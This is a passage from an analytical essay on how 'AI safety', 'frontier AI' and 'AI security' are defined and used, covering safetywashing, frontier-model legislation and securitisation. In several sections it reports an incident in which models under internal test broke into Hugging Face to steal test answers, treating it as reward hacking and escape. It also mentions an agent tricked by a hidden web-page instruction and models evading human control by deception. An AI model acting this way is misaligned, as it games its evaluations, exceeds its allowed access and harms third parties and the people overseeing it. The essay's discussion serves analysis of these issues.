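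Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a way to measure how easily this could happen. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and put all the columns on the same scale. Then they found the weighted combination of tests, PC₁, along which the models differed most:

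Capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. Next they ranked the same models by their results on a safety test and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. At 100% the rankings are identical, at 0% they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%.

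| Test | What it is supposed to measure (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
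| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get a model to break its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge that helps to make biological weapons | −87.5% |

A company could raise its scores on the first four tests by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined had this problem. Bigger models did worse on the last two, so a company would have had to work on those problems specifically to improve its scores.

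Sometimes the choice of formula makes all the difference. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement term

The Brier score's refinement term shrinks as a model gets more answers right, even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for calibration error alone. A company that reported the Brier score could therefore claim better calibration when its model had only learned more facts.

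Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing happens because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people assume that whatever a famous safety team publishes must be about safety. These explanations are plausible, but the correlations don't prove them. In the paper's closest example, which Ren and colleagues call a mistake, Google DeepMind reported a version of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had meant that version only as a comparison.

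A high correlation also doesn't mean that a property is unimportant. If more capable models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are better off in that respect. The finding bears on where to direct effort, since a problem that disappears as models grow needs less work from safety researchers than one that gets worse. It also led Ren and colleagues to define AI safety as limited to research goals that can be measured separately from general ability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count trying to prevent harm by making a model smarter as AI safety, but Ren and colleagues would not.

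The models in the study were small by today's standards, and the correlations may have changed. Ren and colleagues saw signs of this in some older robustness tests, which had perhaps measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer did. Among later critics, Khlaaf and Myers West say that no general test can show that a model is safe, whatever the test correlates with, just as no regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle for every use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead use "safety-washing" for the older charge of distraction, that a company talks about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for its current products.

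### One word for many coalitions

"AI safety" was easy to support because the term was broad. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to have higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. According to the paper, different definitions may explain some of the rise. The later survey described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which few engineers would oppose. Still, researchers could now tell colleagues they worked on AI safety without having to defend a theory about the end of the world.

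The breadth of the term "AI safety" also led people to associate it with content moderation, which the early researchers had not planned for. Social networks and online marketplaces have "trust and safety" departments, which write rules about fraud, harassment, hate speech and child abuse and remove whatever breaks them. Once companies released chatbots to the public, they needed similar rules for what a model could write. Refusing to write a racist joke and refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen both became "safety" features, and chatbots often used the same wording for both refusals.

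People who thought platforms were censoring them now had a reason to distrust AI safety as well. Racial and gender bias had been among the first things developers tried to train out of language models, which helped opponents present the whole field as left-wing politics. Ren and colleagues list this accusation as the "Political Trojan Horse" among common arguments against research on bias. People who worried only about extinction were not part of this dispute, but they also used the name "AI safety".

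Others attacked the word as timid. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety", and he mentioned reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. In their view, AI researchers had made Vance's remark possible by separating the word from that tradition. They may be right that "safety" sounded weaker once it also meant politeness in chatbots, but politicians were already complaining about cautious regulators long before chatbots existed.

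### AI safety and the four cases

What the label covers depends on who is using it:

| Meaning of "AI safety" | Misuse | Escape | Bias | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents (Amodei and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, if the employer didn't intend it | No |
| Future catastrophes | Only if the weapon could kill very many people | As a warning | No | Only on a vast scale |
| Any harm from AI (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
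| System safety (Khlaaf) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The escape is the only case that fits every meaning of AI safety at least partly. It is almost a textbook example of reward hacking, though it involves stolen test answers rather than a robot that covers its eyes. Raji and Dobbe's approach would add questions about the people involved, such as who at OpenAI was watching the test and whether anyone was responsible for stopping it.

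Definitions of AI safety differ most over misuse. When a model helps its user make a weapon, the harm isn't an accident from the user's point of view, and Amodei and colleagues list abuse as a separate problem. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the broad misuse of a technology is an old concern and isn't a hazard in the engineering sense, because there is no particular setting in which to assess it. Yet many people outside the field would mention misuse first if asked what AI safety was for.

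Khlaaf counts the biased hiring tool as a safety problem even if the employer is content with it, because she includes harm that follows from a system's purpose. By the same reasoning, the dictator's obedient AI is a safety problem, since it harms people by working as intended. But somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and Starr observed that autocratic governments set their limits on risk to protect the regime. An engineer who applied those limits could therefore certify the dictator's AI as safe.

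## Frontier AI

"Frontier AI" is a name for a group of machines, and people can use it without saying what they think is wrong with them.

In 2023 the British government used the term "frontier AI" to narrow the subject of the summit it held at Bletchley Park that November. Its introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from one person to the whole world. That definition is about as broad as the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini later proposed, and it covers far too much for a hundred people to discuss in two days. The organisers therefore limited the summit mainly to frontier AI and to two dangers: misuse, and loss of control over advanced systems.

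*Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public by Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, traces the phrase "frontier AI" to about 2018. Many of the early examples are Chinese, and in them the phrase means AI at the forefront of research. In March 2018, for instance, China's science minister promised to train experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". Nerlich found no suggestion of catastrophe in these early uses, and the phrase did not take on that association until July 2023.

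### Three definitions in four months

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for special rules for the most capable "foundation models". Developers train foundation models on broad data, and other people adapt them to many tasks. The paper's 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why the most capable models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning during development. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse. And models spread quickly, because others can copy, steal or reproduce them.

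The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" gave examples of dangerous abilities, including helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. It called for safety standards, a register that would let governments see what companies were building, and enforcement powers, possibly including licences.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, published by Anthropic (2023), included their own definition. The British government gave its definition in the autumn.

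| Source | What makes a general-purpose model "frontier" | Must it be potentially dangerous? | Does a new model only as good as today's best count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | It "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" | Yes | Only if it could be dangerous |
| Frontier Model Forum, July | Its abilities "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | No | No |
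| Bletchley summit, October | Its abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | No | Yes |

Anderljung and colleagues thought that no broadly capable model of the time had yet shown abilities dangerous enough to meet their standard. They wrote "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous.

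Read literally, the Forum's definition can cover a new model only until its release, when it becomes one of the existing models it has to exceed. Yet the Forum admits only companies that both develop and deploy frontier models, so it presumably meant something looser. The British wording, "match or exceed", avoids the problem.

The more important change is that the definition of frontier models stopped mentioning danger. In September 2023, when the British government named the team that later became AISI the Frontier AI Taskforce, it still described frontier models as ones that might severely threaten public safety. By the end of October, its definition for the summit closely followed the Forum's wording and ranked models only by ability. The government said it had built on definitions from "civil society and corporate actors".

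Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit's preparations and fringe events, complained that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term. Nerlich's examples from 2018 are evidence against OpenAI having coined it, and most contributors to the July paper worked elsewhere. The similar wording gives some support to the complaint about the agenda, but it shows only that officials borrowed a definition, and they could have chosen the summit's subject for their own reasons.

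### Relative and fixed lines

The British definition is relative, since whether a model is at the frontier depends on what other models can do. The alternative is a fixed threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a nerve agent or a certain amount of computation used in training.

Computation is easier to measure. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it, so it can tell in advance whether a law will apply. Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as one option, a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They estimated that a run of that size would have cost about $100 million or more in 2023, so the threshold would have exempted universities and small firms.

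Suppose a company trains the world's largest model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. Each year after that, the largest training runs grow fourfold, and better methods cut the computation needed for any given ability to a third of the previous year's level. One law covers all models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Another covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest one.

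| Operations, in units of 10²⁶ | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Fixed line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative line | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Needed to match the first model | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The fixed line covers the first model permanently, even after the model is obsolete, while the relative line stops covering it after about twenty months. A rival that matches the first model in the second year needs only 0.11 units, so neither law applies to it, even though the rival is dangerous if the first model was.

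Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested that the threshold could fall over time by a formula tied to newer models' results on standard tests, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. In the example, a threshold that fell to a third of its value each year would cover the rival, but it would also cover smaller and smaller developers. After five years it would apply to a training run 243 times smaller than the first, which would cost about $400,000 at 2023 prices. Many of the academic groups that the threshold was supposed to exempt could afford that.

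Their other idea was to regulate only models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. The regulated class would shrink as more capable models were shown to be safe. However, a regulator would have to predict which of two models will be more capable, which is difficult because a smaller model with a better algorithm can outperform a larger one.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) defines frontier AI by capability, without a computing threshold. The definition includes agents and robots built on the leading models, and whether a system qualifies depends on its tools and permissions. This approach is closer to how harm happens, because a model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with access to a laboratory's equipment. But the definition is hard to use in a statute, since a developer can't know in advance every tool its customers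 will connect.

### What legislators chose

Legislatures have to define "frontier" more precisely than summits do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that nobody can obey or enforce a rule about a class of products without a way to tell which products belong to it. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, explains that a definition that is too broad subjects harmless models to needless rules, while one that is too narrow leaves out risky models. Three American states and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add a federal definition.

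California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The law has the strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Because the threshold may become outdated, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

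New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10²⁶ threshold, but also required that the computation cost more than $100 million. That version also covered some much cheaper models made by "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This provision was meant to cover the rival in the example above, at least if it had learned from the first model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

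The European Union avoided the word "frontier" in its AI Act. The Act defines a broad class, the "general-purpose AI model", which in the text reproduced by Aspen Digital "displays significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks. Within that class it singles out models "with systemic risk", using both a relative test and a fixed threshold. A model meets the test if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change the number.

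"Systemic risk" also covers more than the Californian term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The European definition includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and treats a model's wide reach as a source of risk. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them.

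The threshold for computers in the American export controls of the 1990s soon went out of date, which suggests that these fixed numbers could too. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* calls the general problem "governance misspecification", in which a law targets something easy to measure that then becomes a worse guide to the harm legislators had in mind. An AI threshold can fail in two ways, as training runs above 10²⁶ operations become common and dangerous abilities become possible below that number.

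### A name that suited ministers and companies

The word "frontier" had positive associations before anyone applied it to dangerous AI. The Oxford English Dictionary, cited by Nerlich, defines the adjective as "pioneering, innovative", though its first example, from 1955, is about guided missiles. John F. Kennedy called his programme the New Frontier. A minister who hopes AI will bring growth can open a summit on frontier AI without seeming to oppose the industry, which would be harder at a summit on extinction risk.

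The British documents present frontier AI as both an opportunity and a risk. The summit's glossary says it offers "the most opportunities" and also presents new risks. A companion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), says it discusses the risks so that people will act on them and the country can "capture the full benefits". Making Science Public compares the phrase to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Palladium's *Frontier Panic*, an essay hostile to the idea, calls the frontier model a "new object of fear and ambition".

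American policymakers found the same balance useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. In its memo *What Are Frontier AI Models*, Third Way asked lawmakers to manage the risks of frontier and other AI while keeping America's lead over China.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all adopted the term "frontier AI", according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The term is a compliment to the companies it describes. A company that warns about its own frontier models also tells customers and investors that it makes some of the best models in the world. A company must build frontier models to join the Frontier Model Forum, so membership marks it as a leader. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*,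 reported the Forum's launch for Fortune as an effort to help write the rules, and suggested that the industry now had its first real lobbying group.

None of this makes the risk imaginary, and some people who promoted the term were frank about the companies' interests. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licences could concentrate power in the few companies that held them, and that regulators who depend on the industry for expertise may come to favour it. They wanted academics and civil society to comment in detail on the proposals before anyone put them into effect.

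### The case for rejecting the word

Gina Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called on people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" because the term itself does harm. That conclusion depends on several claims, which other critics have argued at length:

1. "Frontier" calls up the American West, a place where newcomers took what they found.
2. Powerful people used that picture to justify seizing land and subjugating those who lived there.
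3. AI companies are behaving in a similar way, and the word helps to excuse them.
4. The word also directs attention to the newest models, and to dangers that may never arise, while ordinary systems harm people now.

*How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay on Schneier on Security by Nathan Sanders and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, makes the colonial argument most fully. They say the idea of land up for grabs served as a "permission structure" for imperialism and exploitation in American history. For most of a century, historians followed Frederick Jackson Turner, who in 1893 credited the frontier with making Americans self-reliant. Many historians began to stress what settlers did to other people only in the 1980s.

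Schneier and Sanders then draw parallels between the frontier and AI. Gold miners in California trespassed on public land and were still allowed to claim the minerals, and AI companies train models on copyrighted work without settled legal authority. OpenAI's contractors in Kenya earned little more than a dollar an hour for labelling data that included descriptions of murder and child abuse. Schneier and Sanders say this isn't comparable to slavery. They argue that growth on a frontier seems to burden no one, when in fact it burdens other people.

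The history is sound, and so are many of the complaints about the industry. The claim that the word "frontier" helps to excuse the industry's conduct is weaker. Companies had strong commercial reasons to copy books and hire cheap labour, whatever they called their models, and the essay offers no evidence that a different name would have restrained them. Its remedies are labour standards, a publicly owned alternative to corporate AI and perhaps a cap on profits, none of which depends on a change of vocabulary. Civil liberties campaigners have used the metaphor too. As Schneier and Sanders mention, the founders of the best-known American group for civil liberties online called it the Electronic Frontier Foundation. And the Chinese minister who spoke of "frontier AI" in 2018, like the Chinese researchers who wrote about it in 2019, was probably not thinking of the American West.

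The claim about neglected harms is much stronger, because the organisers of the Bletchley summit put the exclusion in writing, saying that misinformation, bias and mass automation were best left to existing international bodies and each country's own policies. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics whom Nerlich quotes, objected that systems for policing, job interviews and passport checks had already proved inaccurate and prejudiced. He said that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems". Stilgoe and others discussed policing, workers' rights and the climate at a fringe event the day before the summit opened.

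This clearly shows that the label excludes ordinary systems. It does little to show that the government was hiding the omission, because it said publicly what it was leaving out and where it thought the subject belonged.

### The defence of a narrow law

People who defend the term say that a law about exceptional models doesn't have to cover every harm from AI, any more than a law about nuclear reactors has to cover faulty wiring. Anderljung and colleagues called frontier regulation "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and said that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems too. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly said that the summit's focus was understandable because the newest models pose unusual problems, but that policymakers shouldn't neglect traditional AI.

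*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the practical argument that only a few companies build frontier models, so a government can keep track of them without hiring thousands of new officials. Hiring software, by contrast, comes from many vendors, and thousands of employers use it in different ways. Society is also likely to be least prepared for whatever frontier models are the first to do.

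Some support comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy campaign group with very different priorities. It argues that "AI" covers many different things, and that a chatbot for children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets grocery prices. If that is right, one law for all AI would serve victims of discrimination badly. They would do better with a discrimination law that applies to the employer whether a person or a machine made the decision.

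*Anticipatory AI Ethics* responds to the complaint that the dangers are speculative by arguing that people can usefully think ahead if they stick to futures they can understand from what they already know about AI and society. This argument would justify rules against a model helping with a cyberattack more easily than rules against a machine nobody can yet describe.

The defence of a narrow law is right in principle, but it depends on other laws existing. In 2023 the British government could point to its equality legislation, which already covered hiring. It also pointed to its white paper on AI regulation, which proposed relying on existing regulators, with no new statute at first. But someone rejected by a machine may have a right not to suffer discrimination and still have no practical way to find out that it happened. If legislators pass the frontier law and never pass the others, the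 critics will have been right about the effect, even if nobody intended it.

### Frontier AI and the four cases

The label covers the misuse case only if the model is advanced enough. Anderljung and colleagues excluded specialised models, including plainly dangerous ones. They mention a drug-discovery program that identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers told it to look for toxic molecules. They thought more targeted laws should deal with such tools. The British government's scope for the summit was wider and included some narrow systems with dangerous abilities.

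The escape fits the idea of frontier AI well. Evading human control was one of the July paper's examples of a dangerous ability, and loss of control was one of the summit's two subjects. OpenAI was still testing the models internally when they broke into Hugging Face, which supports the paper's argument that rules have to begin during development, before release. But the theft of test answers falls far short of the fifty casualties or billion dollars in damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

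Like "existential risk," the term "frontier AI" usually excludes the biased hiring tool, but because of the model it runs on rather than the size of the harm. If the employer's vendor built the tool on one of the leading models, it does run on frontier AI, but a law about catastrophic risk would still not protect the people the tool rejects. The European Act covers hiring tools separately, listing them among its "high-risk" uses whatever model they run on.

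The dictator's obedient AI may not be at the frontier, since finding dissidents in a database of messages doesn't require the best model in the world. The label also gives no reason to care who commands the AI. Frontier rules could even help the dictator. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that corrupt or authoritarian regimes could abuse the power to restrict advanced AI, for example by licensing only the developers that served them.

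### When the frontier moves on

In 2023, the British government listed the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, among those at the frontier. None of those versions meets the same definition now. But a model doesn't become less capable when a better one appears, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen in its first year can still do so two years later.

Open models are a serious problem for a relative definition of frontier AI. Their developers publish the trained model itself, so anybody can download it, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and nobody can recall the copies. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) predicted that a few companies would build the frontier models and that open ones would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". When a frontier model has a dangerous ability, the company that runs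 it can watch how customers use that ability and cut off those who abuse it. If open models follow two years behind, the same ability is available to everyone two years later, when a relative definition no longer counts it as a frontier matter.

There is a reasonable argument for no longer treating old models as frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues called frontier AI a "dynamic category" partly because society's defences improve. If software companies have spent two years using the best models to find and repair flaws in their products, an open model that later reaches the same skill will find fewer flaws to exploit. This argument is more convincing for software than for biology, because a company can send out a repair overnight, while a vaccine takes months to develop and much longer to reach most people.

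A fixed computing threshold would still cover some of these models, but it would miss those that reach the same level with less computation. Somebody could also publish a model just below the threshold for others to train further. California's rule that later training counts towards the total closes this loophole only if officials can find whoever did the training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal requirements for publishing models that used a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold.

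They also recognised that their approach assumes highly capable models will stay expensive. If millions of people could make or run one, they wrote, governments might have to do more to regulate how people use models and to defend against dangerous uses. That could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA, repairing software faster and improving surveillance for new diseases. These measures would work against old and new models alike, but they belong more to public health and national security than to the supervision of a few AI companies.

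## AI security and how it differs from AI safety

Computer scientists were using "AI security" years before a government used it in an institute's name. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), early researchers mostly studied how an attacker could fool a narrow program, such as one that recognises images or detects fraud. The term now also covers spies who steal models, criminals who use them, and models that attack the computers they run on.

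### Accidents and attackers

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two terms by intent. They define AI safety as the property of an AI system "to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, agents of foreign states and malicious insiders.

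They illustrate the difference with a message, m, that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice adds a checksum, a number that anyone can calculate from the message:

S = CRC(m)

Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number is different he knows something went wrong. But this won't stop Eve, who changes the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a formula that also uses a secret key, k, which only she and Bob have:

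S = MAC(m, k)

Noise doesn't choose which errors to make, but Eve does. A check that catches nearly all random errors may therefore catch none of hers.

A system can be safe without being secure, or the reverse. A self-driving car may drive well but be easy to hack, while a medical system may protect patients' records but give biased diagnoses. Work on one can also harm the other. For example, making a model easier to inspect can help both engineers and attackers find its faults.

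Lin and colleagues want to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, because the two require different tools. Many people use "safety" to cover both. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 counted malicious use as a safety problem, as the British government had done at the Bletchley summit.

### When the attacker is the AI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. By Lin and colleagues' definition, this was a safety failure because no person wanted the models to do it, and they list misaligned objectives under safety. But Hugging Face had an intruder looking for something valuable, which is a security failure in every respect except that the intruder was not human, and Lin and colleagues list only human adversaries.

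One could reply that the models intended the attack, but then the classification depends on whether a model can have intentions. Neither company needed to settle that question before it acted. Hugging Face would have had to fix the same vulnerability if a human attacker had used it. OpenAI had to find out why its models went outside the test at all, which it couldn't learn from improvements to Hugging Face's security.

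In the distinction between AI security and AI safety, intent helps to decide who is to blame and predicts whether the source of the harm will adapt to a defence. Eve, the eavesdropper in cryptography examples, means harm and adapts, while noise on the line does neither. An AI agent can search for a gap in a defence as Eve does, even though nobody meant any harm.

The distinction between AI safety and AI security still helps in choosing tools, provided it is based on whether the source of the harm will look for a way around the defence, rather than on whether anyone meant harm. But it can't be used to divide incidents between a safety department and a security department, since the escape falls under both.

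Some people worried about extinction had already argued about the difference between security and safety when they discussed replacements for "AI safety". One proposed "security" because it sounded more prestigious, and because security researchers' methods seemed more relevant to dangerous AI than those of existing safety or ethics fields. Another objected that boat security means keeping thieves away, while boat safety means keeping people from falling overboard, and that alignment is more like boat safety. This person added that if the adversary is a superintelligence, it may already be too late. The reply was that advanced AI has an adversary built in, like a boat that could think.

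Gekker and colleagues' definition of AI security includes using information security techniques to contain and control "potentially malicious AI agents". The experts they consulted ranked the field's most cost-effective priorities, and research on how an AI might attack the computers that host it came fifth.

### Protecting AI and protecting a country

"Clarify language" came ninth on the same list. Gekker and colleagues point out that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from cyber threats or the implications of advanced AI for national security. They warn that without a common language, funders, researchers and policymakers may work separately and miss chances to cooperate.

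Three invented incidents show how far apart the meanings are:

| Incident | Is it about protecting AI systems from attackers? | Is it about protecting a country from AI-enabled threats? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service steals an unreleased model | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden instruction on a web page tricks a shop's AI agent into revealing customers' addresses | Yes | No |
| A terrorist plans an attack with a model that anyone can download | No | Yes |

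People confuse AI security with AI safety because of model theft, since the most valuable models are both targets for thieves and possible weapons. But a company could protect its model perfectly from theft while paying customers used it for fraud. And a model that its developer has released for anyone to download can still be dangerous, even though nobody needs to steal it.

Gekker and colleagues' definition covers much of both meanings. It includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and testing whether models make cyberattacks easier. They say that AI's broader role in national strategy is not their main subject, yet their experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They also disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from their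 recommendations.

The British renaming produced the same confusion. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented the change as a shift towards cybersecurity, but its examples of "security" included chemical weapons. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to a third meaning of "security", the use of AI by the armed forces and security services.

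### One word for both

According to *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, English is one of the few languages that have separate words for safety and security. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, German uses *Sicherheit* and Spanish uses *seguridad*. AISI's old and new names would be identical if translated literally into any of these languages.

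Translators from Chinese into English have to choose between "security" and "safety". A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Its own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, changed "security" to "safety" in its May 2026 translation because, according to a translator's note, the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage.

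Neither "safety" nor "security" fits the whole document. The translators do use "security" in the passage that requires companies to check their models for backdoors and repair vulnerabilities in their code. In a single paragraph, they also call one companion standard "Safety Specifications" and another "Security Specifications".

Much of the standard is about content. A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", and at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk. The standard applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Either title could mislead English readers, who might expect the standard to address malfunctions or break-ins rather than the worry that a chatbot will stir up the public.

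Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences by looking at which words occur near "safety" in European, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of fifteen words along the texts and scored pairs of words with a standard formula:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of windows that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.383). The closest neighbour of *anquan* was "stability" (0.242).

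Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. They used a fifteen-word window that moves one word at a time, so each use of a word is counted in fifteen windows. Their European result is well supported, since "health" was in 975 windows and "safety" was in 715 of those. The American result is very weak, because "robustness" was in only fifteen windows and so seems to have been used only once. By the same arithmetic, "stability" occurred about nine times in the Chinese texts. The Chinese standard is better evidence that *anquan* extends to public order, because its drafters wrote that purpose into the introduction.

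### How something becomes a matter of security

A minister who calls AI a security matter is usually asking for more than better engineering. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, scholars of international relations, described this kind of request in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They called the process securitisation, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains its parts:

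1. Someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that a threat to survival exists.
2. The speaker names what is threatened. This is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religion or the planet's climate.
3. The speaker asks for emergency measures that normal rules would not allow, such as special powers or the use of force.
4. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts the claim. If it doesn't, the attempt has failed.

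Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have suspended civil rights to fight terrorism, not to prevent traffic accidents. Buzan and his colleagues, like the sociologists who study claims-making, were explaining how people come to treat something as a danger, a process that doesn't depend on how great the danger is.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts about AI. They distinguished the language of threat, which involves an enemy and calls for exceptional measures, from the language of risk, which involves possible future harm and calls for precautions. Two official documents were far apart:

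| Share of coded passages | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| About militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| About regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes partly from the institutions, since a security commission exists to look for threats. But the documents also come from different years and presidencies, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

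They found that scientists more often spoke of a threat to all humanity, and they put the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction in this group. The statement fits the theory only partly, because its signatories named a threat to survival but asked for AI to be a "global priority" and proposed no emergency measure.

It matters whether people who talk about AI security want to protect humanity or one country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the "free world" was in danger, particularly from China. The forum post *Against Aschenbrenner* uses securitisation theory to criticise him. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that attempts to unite states against a danger to humanity have mostly failed because rival powers put their own security first. In *Existential security*, Hobson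 (2023) credits Sears with breaking new ground by openly embracing the logic of security on behalf of the whole world.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people resist talk of a threat when they have direct experience of the technology, but show little resistance when the threat is abstract. If so, an audience would be easier to convince of an emergency over superintelligence than over software that an office uses every day.

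### The case for the security frame

Some protection is too expensive for a company alone. Gekker and colleagues use a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute. They estimate that an AI company could defend itself against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones within two or three. Defending against a state that spends billions would take at least five years and require government help, because companies can't run their own counterintelligence services or set up classified sites. Companies also have too little reason to pay for this defense, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Calling the work national security gives a government a familiar reason to pay for it and the legal powers to take part.

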